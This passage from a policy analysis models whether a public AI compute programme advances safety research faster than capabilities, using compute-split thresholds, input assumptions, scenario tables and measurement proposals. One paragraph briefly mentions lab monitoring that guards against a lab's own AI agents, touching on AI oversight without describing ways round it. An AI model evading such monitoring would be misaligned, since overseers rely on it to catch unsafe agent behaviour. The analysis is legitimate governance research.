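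Other estimates for labs are even less direct. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. Their example account gives 64% of compute to capability research and 4% to other research, which would make the threshold 5.9%. These figures are only illustrative, and they use a strict definition that counts any work that helps capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also helps safety.

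Counting publications probably overstates safety's share of lab research, because labs have good reasons to publish safety work and keep their best training methods secret. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, used a language model to classify the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that a company blog and an index of papers aren't comparable. Headcounts also suggest a small share. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

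The answer would change a lot if monitoring counted as safety research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the compute overhead of the system that OpenAI announced in August. If a lab that uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for capability research added 20 units of monitoring, safety's share would rise from 6% to 22%. But monitoring mostly protects a lab from its own agents and produces little knowledge that others can use, so it is better to leave it out.

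| Basis for the split | Safety against capabilities | Threshold | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's example | 4 : 64 | 5.9% | Illustration |
| Anthropic's research compute | 6 : 94 | 6% | One company's estimate for one week |
| Papers at leading conferences in 2026 | 8.3 : 91.7 | 8.3% | Count of papers, not compute |
| Gan's reference split | 5 : 50 | 9.1% | Assumption about one lab |

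The calculation below uses a threshold of 5 units of safety research to 50 of capability research. This is the highest of the four thresholds, so it is the hardest for the programme to pass. Under the proportional test, it means one unit of safety research makes up for 10 units of capability research, the top of MATS's range.

### The inputs

Five thousand chips running continuously for a year would provide 43.8 million GPU-hours. In practice, chips are sometimes idle or under repair, and CSET notes that full use is uncommon. At 80% use, researchers would get about 35 million GPU-hours. If half of those go to applied science, AI research gets 17.5 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips running continuously for a year.

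This is much more generous than the early NAIRR pilot, which had about as much computing power but gave AI projects less than 3% of its annual capacity.

| Input | Base value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 35 million a year | Calculated from an assumed 80% use |
| Part used for applied science | 50% | Assumed |
| Marginal safety share of the AI research | 8.3% | Inferred from a measured share of papers |
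| Worldwide split | 5 : 50 | Assumed |
| Chips doing AI research worldwide | 2 million H100 equivalents | Inferred from estimates for two companies |
| Relative productivity of extra compute, safety against capabilities | 1 | Assumed |
| Uptake by labs, compared with the average finding in each field | 40% for safety, 60% for capabilities | Assumed |
| Part of the gain that would not have come anyway | 60% for safety, 40% for capabilities | Assumed |
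| Spillover from safety to capabilities | None at first, then 30% | Assumed |
| Time until the capability and the safeguard | 4 years and 6 years | Assumed |

None of these inputs directly measures what the calculation needs. The 8.3% comes closest, but it describes published papers, not the use of new chips. It is also higher than the earlier best guess of 6%, which allowed for safety papers using less compute. The higher figure is appropriate for comparison with a worldwide split that makes no such allowance. With the allowance on both sides, the comparison would be roughly 6% against Anthropic's 6%, which is also close to a tie. This is to be expected, because a programme that accepts whatever good applications arrive will usually support about the same mix of research as the field already does.

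The worldwide figure of 2 million chips is probably too low, which would make the programme look more important than it is. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 870,000 chips for research and training at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*. Other developers' chips add to the total, and all of these companies have been growing.

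The uptake figures come from the earlier example, in which labs were slower to use academic safety findings. The next row favours safety, because companies are less likely to develop safety methods themselves. It uses a rough fraction of each gain in place of counterfactual acceleration, which is a length of time. Multiplying the two rows leaves 24% of the nominal gain in both fields, so the differences between the fields cancel out. Other guesses would be just as defensible and wouldn't produce this balance.

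### The base case

The programme provides about 1.5 million GPU-hours a year for safety research and 16.1 million for capability research, so it fails the absolute measure by a factor of about 11.

For the proportional measure, 2,000 chips are 0.1% of the world's 2 million, or 0.055 of the 55 units. The net growth in each field is

safety: 0.083 × 0.055 × 0.24 / 5 = 0.022%

capabilities: 0.917 × 0.055 × 0.24 / 50 = 0.024%

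Capability research therefore grows slightly faster. Safety's 8.3% share of the compute is just below the threshold of 5/55, or 9.1%. The programme would reach the threshold if an extra 0.8% of its AI research compute, about 140,000 GPU-hours a year, went to safety instead of capabilities.

Now suppose 30% of the programme's safety work also counts as capability work. For every unit of compute, capabilities get 1 − *m* from capability projects and 0.3*m* from safety projects, so the condition becomes

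*m*/5 > (1 − 0.7*m*)/50,

which gives a threshold of about 9.3%. This assumes that safety research elsewhere has no such spillover. If it has the same one, the threshold goes back to 9.1%.

By the same simple arithmetic, the programme brings the capability forward by 8.5 hours and the safeguard by 11.5 hours, so the period of exposure shrinks by three hours. The programme passes the timing measure because the safeguard is further away than the capability. The threshold safety share on this measure is 6.25%, so a programme with a 6% share would fail all three measures.

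If more compute can't hurry the safeguard at all, the exposure grows by 8.5 hours.

### Three other cases

The case favourable to safety uses the top of the earlier range for the safety share and assumes that labs adopt safety findings as readily as capability findings. The case favourable to capabilities uses the bottom of the range, halves the productivity of safety compute and adds the 30% spillover. The last case keeps the base values but reserves 30% of AI research compute for safety. Substitution cancels half of the added hours, so the net safety share is 19.2%. In every case, labs adopt 60% of the capability findings, and 40% of the resulting gains would not have happened otherwise.

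| | Base | Favourable to safety | Favourable to capabilities | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of AI research | 8.3% | 12% | 3% | 19.2% |
| Relative productivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uptake of safety findings | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Safety gains that would not have come anyway | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Spillover | None | None | 30% | None |
| Threshold for the proportional test | 9.1% | 6.3% | 42% | 9.1% |
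| GPU-hours a year, safety against capabilities | 1.5 million against 16.1 million | 2.1 million against 15.4 million | 0.5 million against 17.0 million | 3.4 million against 14.2 million |
| Growth, safety against capabilities | 0.022% against 0.024% | 0.048% against 0.023% | 0.001% against 0.026% | 0.051% against 0.021% |
| Period of exposure | 3 hours shorter | 17 hours shorter | 8 hours longer | 19 hours shorter |

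All four cases fail the absolute measure. The reserve changes the proportional result more than all the optimistic assumptions in the second case combined, and the government controls it. But a reserve of this size isn't enough in the pessimistic case, where the programme would fall well short of the 42% threshold even if it put 30% of its AI research compute into safety with no substitution.

These effects are tiny compared with what the labs do. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could supply the compute for the programme's whole year of AI research in about 20 hours. In the base case, the year's safety research would take them about 100 minutes. Academic safety researchers would still notice the difference, because the base case gives them as much compute as 166 chips running all year, about twice the computing power of the CAIS cluster.

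The table is useful for comparing versions of a programme and for seeing how easily the answer changes, but its hours are not forecasts. The simple arithmetic behind them probably overstates the gains, and Gan's model would cut the 8.5 hours for capabilities to about one. The calculation also assumes that the programme keeps its 0.1% of the world's research compute until the capability and the safeguard arrive, so it would have to expand as fast as the labs do. The hours are also averages over very uneven outcomes. Most such programmes would probably not change either date, while one might support an advance as important as the attention mechanism or a safeguard that every lab adopts.

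### Which inputs reverse the answer

With all inputs at their base values, the programme fails the proportional test and passes the timing test. The next table varies one input at a time, holding the others at their base values, and shows which part of each input's range would reverse either result.

| Input | Range tested | Reverses the proportional answer | Reverses the timing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
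| Safety's share of research worldwide | 4% to 12% | 54% of the range | Under 1% |
| Uptake of academic safety findings | 10% to 70% | 43% | 32% |
| Relative productivity | 0.5 to 1.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Safety gains that would not have come anyway | 40% to 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Safety's share of the programme's AI research | 3% to 12% | 32% | 36% |
| Time until the safeguard | 4 to 8 years | Never | 10% |
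| Spillover | 0% to 100% | Never | Never |
| Part used for applied science | 20% to 80% | Never | Never |
| Part of the hours in use | 50% to 90% | Never | Never |

The worldwide split ranks first on the proportional test but hardly affects timing. Across both columns, uptake and the programme's own safety share reverse the answer most often. This ranking depends on the ranges, which are judgments. The formula uses only the product of uptake, productivity and the part of the safety gains that wouldn't have come anyway, so these three rank differently only because some are less certain than others. Raising any one of them by about 11% would be enough to pass the proportional test.

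The last three rows show where a funder needn't spend much effort, at least in a general programme.

The worldwide split may also change. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow down. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls to 20% of a company's compute. If other research stayed at 4%, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and a general programme that had only just passed would fail even though it hadn't changed. That is a reason to make any reserve larger than the current threshold requires.

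### What a programme could measure within a year

A programme could, within weeks, measure its compute hours and the share used for applied science, because a shared machine already has to record which project runs each job.

The programme could estimate within a few months how much of its compute goes to safety research by adapting the records that Dean and Larsen propose for companies. For each research job, the operators would log who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by type of research. The programme would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. Disclosure would be easier than at a frontier lab, since most academics intend to publish their work anyway.

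The sorting needs a rule for doubtful cases. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. They designed this rule for companies with a reason to disguise their work. A university programme that copied it would report a lower safety share, so it should use a worldwide figure calculated just as strictly.

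These records give the average share rather than the marginal share, which the test requires. The programme could make a first estimate of the marginal share by classifying the applications it narrowly rejected and asking grantees about their own chips.

The programme could partly measure two other inputs in the same year. To estimate spillover, it could require safety projects that change a model to report the model's general ability before and after the change. To estimate roughly how much of the research would have happened anyway, it could count papers that rival those by past users of public machines.

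Uptake would take longer to measure. Barnett's method of reviewing technical reports can show which academic ideas are in open models, but a new grant's results may take years to reach those models. Interviews with safety teams might help sooner. Relative productivity is even harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for safety progress, so a funder will probably have to keep testing a range of values.

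The worldwide split depends on the companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. This would replace the weakest input in the proportional test with something close to a measurement. The figures might still be too imprecise to settle a close case. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their example gives to research outside capabilities.
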